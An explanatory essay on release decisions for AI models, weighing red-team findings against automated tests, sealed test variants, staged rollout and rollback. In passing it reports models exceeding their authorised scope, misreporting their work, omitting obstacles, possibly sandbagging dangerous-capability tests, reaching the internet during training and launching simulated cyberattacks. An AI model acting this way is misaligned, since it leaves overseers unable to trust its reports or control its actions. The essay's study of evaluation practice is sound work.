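If someone overrules a tester's objection, the record should contain the objection in the tester's own words, the evidence, the reason for the decision and the name of the person who made it. The tester should be able to read the reply and add to it. It also helps if both sides write down predictions that someone can check after the release, such as "fewer than ten complaints a week about flattery". If the reviewers disagreed, the record should include the vote, since the chief executive learns more from a two-to-one split than from the word "confirmed".

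### The decision about B

B's estimated violation rate on the harmful-requests gate was 3.2%, against a limit of 3%, and the estimate was too uncertain to decide whether B passed. Suppose people have since labelled many more of B's own responses, and B is now safely under the limit and has passed the other automated gates, but the six failures that the red team found remain.

Five of the six failures reproduce on the release candidate. The sixth doesn't recur in 20 reruns, but that is too few to rule it out, so the company will test it again on the next candidate. The model judge catches only two of the five reproduced failures, so it isn't reliable enough to grade more conversations like them. The company writes 50 variants of each reproduced failure and runs both models on all 250, and people grade the 500 answers without knowing which model wrote them.

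| Finding | B fails | A fails | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 26 |
| 2 | 11 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 |
| All | 45 of 250 (18%) | 10 of 250 (4%) | 14 |

The gap is 14 points, give or take about 5, by the usual formula for two independent rates. That formula treats the 250 variants as unrelated, but they come from only five findings. The five gaps in the last column vary a lot, and an interval based on them is 14 points, give or take about 10. The narrower interval is adequate if the company cares only about these five weaknesses. The wider one would apply to other weaknesses of the same kind if the five were a random sample of them.

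The red team found these five weaknesses by attacking B, so they are not a random sample. A may have other weaknesses that nobody looked for. The table shows that B is worse than A on these five, but not that B is less safe overall. To compare their overall safety, the red team would have to spend the same time attacking A.

B still passes the harmful-requests gate despite the judge's misses, because that result is now based on human labels of B's own responses. But the misses affect future tests. If the judge catches 18 of B's 45 failures on the variants, its sensitivity to this kind of violation is 40%, with an interval of roughly 27% to 55%. The company should add these answers to its labelled sample as a separate type of content.

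The seriousness of the gap depends on what the failures are and how often users would encounter them. If one in 20,000 of B's million daily conversations resembles the variants, that is 50 conversations a day. B would fail in about nine of them and A in about two, so B would produce about seven more failures a day, or about 2,500 more a year.

If the failures are dangerously high doses of medicine, the company should block B and repair it. It might be able to release B earlier by sending dosing questions to A, if it can reliably identify them. If the failures are refusals to give the safe dose of a common painkiller, seven more poor answers in a million matter less than B's improvements elsewhere, and the company can accept them with a written reason and a date for a fix. If even one of the five is a confirmed case of encouraging suicide, the company can't release B, and the variants are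 useful only for guiding the repair.

When the findings vary in severity, the company has to consider each one separately. Fifty variants are too few to compare the models on finding 5, because a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about a third of the time even if both models were equally likely to fail. But B's failure rate on those variants could plausibly be from 3% to 19%, and for a dangerous dose even 3% may be too high, regardless of A's failure rate.

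The estimate of 50 conversations a day also assumes ordinary use. If someone publishes one of the attacks and 1,000 people a day copy it, B will fail about 180 times a day at its average rate.

### Turning findings into tests

Developers need to see examples of a failure in order to repair it, but the company can't use those same examples to check the repair. It could give the developers 30 of the 50 variants of each finding and withhold the other 20. For five findings, that makes 150 variants for the repair and 100 for the release gate. The developers also get the original conversations, which they need to understand what went wrong.

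The repaired B might fail 2 of the 150 variants its developers have seen and 9 of the 100 sealed ones. Its failure rate, previously 18%, would then be about 1% on the seen variants and 9% on the sealed ones, with an interval of roughly 5% to 16% for the sealed rate. Based on the sealed variants, the repair would probably have removed about half of the problem. If the company requires B to do no worse than A's 4%, the repaired model still wouldn't be ready.

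This check works only if the sealed variants differ from the others. If the 50 variants are one sentence with 50 different drug names, a random split puts near-copies on both sides, and both groups will look repaired. The sealed group should use other wordings, languages and lengths of conversation, preferably written by someone who doesn't know how the developers plan to fix the fault. It should also include similar but harmless requests, to check whether the repair has made B refuse too much.

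Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford commented on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the underlying cause, and that developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

After the decision, the company can add the sealed variants to the rotating part of the golden set if they meet its standards, but it should add only a few from each finding. If it added all 100 to a set of 1,000, about a tenth of the score would depend on five weaknesses that one red team happened to find.

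### When the tests fail and the red team is satisfied

Sometimes a model instead fails the automated tests and passes with human testers. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2 describes a test that inserts known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content. GPT-5.2 Instant did worse on it than GPT-5.1 Instant, though better than an earlier GPT-5 model. OpenAI investigated and attributed some, but not all, of the errors to the grader.

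A test of GPT-5.5 based on realistic user traffic showed increases in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human, along with large improvements on other problems. OpenAI thought false positives might explain the increases and planned to investigate. thezvi replied in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its own test has to assume the worst until it does. This is the right default for a blocking test, because otherwise a developer could dismiss any bad result by suggesting that the grader was wrong.

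If the red team is satisfied with B but B fails the automated test, the red team's finding is weak evidence that the test is wrong, because the team may never have tried the situations in which B fails. The company should have people read the failed answers blind, mixed with others. They should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, because reviewing only the failed answers could lower B's failure count but not raise it. If the gate was faulty, the company corrects the items or the judge for both models and recalculates the result. If the failures are real, B fails the gate, and the company gives the red team the transcripts so that it can find out what it missed.

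Tests of dangerous capabilities need a different rule, because a low score suggests the model is safe. In his review of GPT-6.2, thezvi notes that OpenAI's own biological tests showed very little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is hard to confirm, but there are many more ways for a model to score below its ability than above it. When evaluators disagree about a dangerous capability, the highest credible result should therefore count for more than the average.

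### Should the red team have a veto?

The GPT-4o episode seems to support giving human testers a veto, since they correctly noticed a problem that the metrics missed. The main argument against a veto is that testers can always find some failure. A model that fails once in 2,000 attempts has about a 70% chance of failing at least once in the 2,400 attempts that ten testers make in a week. If the red team could block a release over any failure, almost no model would pass, and users would stay on the deployed model, which has failures of its own.

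Testers' general impressions have a similar problem. Lambert writes that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about them. Many programmers considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because of its hallucinations and odd behaviour. Lambert thinks these problems were minor, but a tester with a veto might have blocked the release because of them.

How much an objection should count depends on how often testers object to good models. Imagine that one candidate in ten is bad and that testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. After an objection, the probability that the candidate is bad is

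(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%.

By the cost rule, that probability is high enough to block the model if a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false block, but not if the two are about equally bad. If testers objected to only 5% of good models, the probability would be 64%, and blocking would make sense in both cases. OpenAI has not said how many testers objected to the GPT-4o update, or how often testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning looked at the time.

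A sensible compromise is to let the red team delay any release but block one only for failures on the fourth gate's list. Even for those failures, the company should set the number of testing hours in advance and require confirmation, because otherwise the team could search until it found something. A critical failure found after those hours but before the launch should still stop B, since ignoring it would be reckless. The same failure would then have to count against A as well.

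A red team with a veto would still have to judge which failures justify blocking a release. The product team is under pressure to launch, but testers get credit for finding failures and don't face the consequences when a model is blocked. It makes more sense to give the final decision on serious findings to someone who is accountable both for releasing a model that isn't ready and for blocking one that is.

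### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided against its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns*, 2026). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

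The model had improved in one respect. It was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Jain describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. This resembles the trade-off between harmful answers and over-refusal. A model that asks permission before every step would never exceed its authority, but few people would want to use it. A release gate for this kind of model needs pairs of similar tasks, one in which the model should stop and ask and one in which it should continue.

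OpenAI followed several steps of the procedure. It held the release and apparently compared the model with earlier ones, since Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes more deception than in those models. It planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and reward the correct behaviour in further training.

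Outsiders can't check the other steps. The statements and press reports don't give failure rates, the standard the model had to meet, or whether OpenAI had set that standard beforehand. They refer to internal tests without separating human testers' findings from automated results, so the two may not have differed for GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez also welcomed the decision, and said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

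### GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared seven weeks later, on November 17. According to the overview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI saw regressions in the jailbreak resistance of both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and planned, at launch, to offer the version of Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group that it had approved separately.

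OpenAI repaired what it could, restricted the riskiest use and released the models with some of the regression remaining. That can be a reasonable choice under the procedure, and the release had clear benefits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But a repair that moves the refusal boundary especially needs to be checked for over-refusal and tested against new attacks, because a model that refuses more requests will resist more jailbreaks even if the underlying weakness is still there.

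Another finding is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's September decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which it made partly because of how that model reported its work to users. The GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 may well report its work better than GPT-6.1 did, or its omissions may be less serious, but the overview compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the earlier released model. A written reason for accepting the finding would make clear which explanation applied.

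The overview also doesn't say whether people or programs noticed the loss of jailbreak resistance. If human testers found it after the automated tests had passed, the case would support spending more on human testing before each release. The automated tests may instead have caught it, which would mean they worked as intended.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the candidate to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of customers on September 3, 2026, and planned to release it more widely over the following days. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI also limited the model to defensive security work, such as reviewing code, and blocked it from creating exploits, with more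 access to come later for vetted users. However, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

A larger stage is more likely to reveal rare failures. If B gets 1% of the company's conversations for three days, it will handle 30,000. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing, while one that occurs once in a million has a 3% chance. More users or more time would help, but only if someone is looking for the failure. GPT-4o's A/B test was in effect a first stage. The model's sycophancy was probably already visible in those conversations, but OpenAI had no measure that would detect it.

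During each stage, the company should therefore have people read a sample of B's conversations, including some on topics where the red team found problems. Volunteers, like those in OpenAI's alpha phase, are more likely to report problems but may not resemble ordinary users.

### Rolling back

The company should write its rollback rule before the release, when nobody has a launch to defend. For B, it could return everyone to A after one confirmed critical failure, or if a labelled sample shows clearly more serious violations than the company expected from the gate results. Rolling back requires less evidence than releasing, because going back to A for a few days does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

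Someone on duty must be able to start the rollback without calling a meeting. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet on September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. OpenAI has since told two members of Congress that it is developing ways to shut down its models automatically, according to Bensinger.

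The invented company should also practise switching back to the old model, A, and keep it available for at least a month. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to return users to the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the system stable and avoid new problems. A staged release limits the damage before the switch back is complete. Over four days, a bad model would handle four million conversations if everyone had it, and 40,000 if the release were still at 1%.

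Since some harm can't be undone, even a well-practised rollback is a poor reason to accept a critical finding.

### Comparing the gate's predictions with what happened

After each release, the company can check the gate's results against real conversations. Suppose it repairs B again, B fails 4% of a new set of sealed variants, the same as A, and the company releases it. If 50 conversations a day resemble the variants, there will be about 1,500 in a month. People label a random 500 of them and find 45 failures, but a 4% failure rate would give only 20. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. The variants may have been easier than real conversations, or users may have found new versions of the attack. In either case, the company should correct the variants before it tests the next candidate.

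The predictions have to be specific, because different measures can disagree about which of two models is safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AFP reported that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than Sol. Both results could be accurate, since the settings and behaviours differ, but a prediction that Astra would be "safer than Sol" would be impossible to score.

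The company should keep the same record for people's judgements. If it has overruled 12 objections over two years and five of them proved right, it should ask whether it overrules testers too readily. The objections it upheld are harder to check, because the blocked models never reached users. It could replay recent conversations through a few of those models and have people grade the answers blind. This would give a rough idea of how many good models it had blocked.
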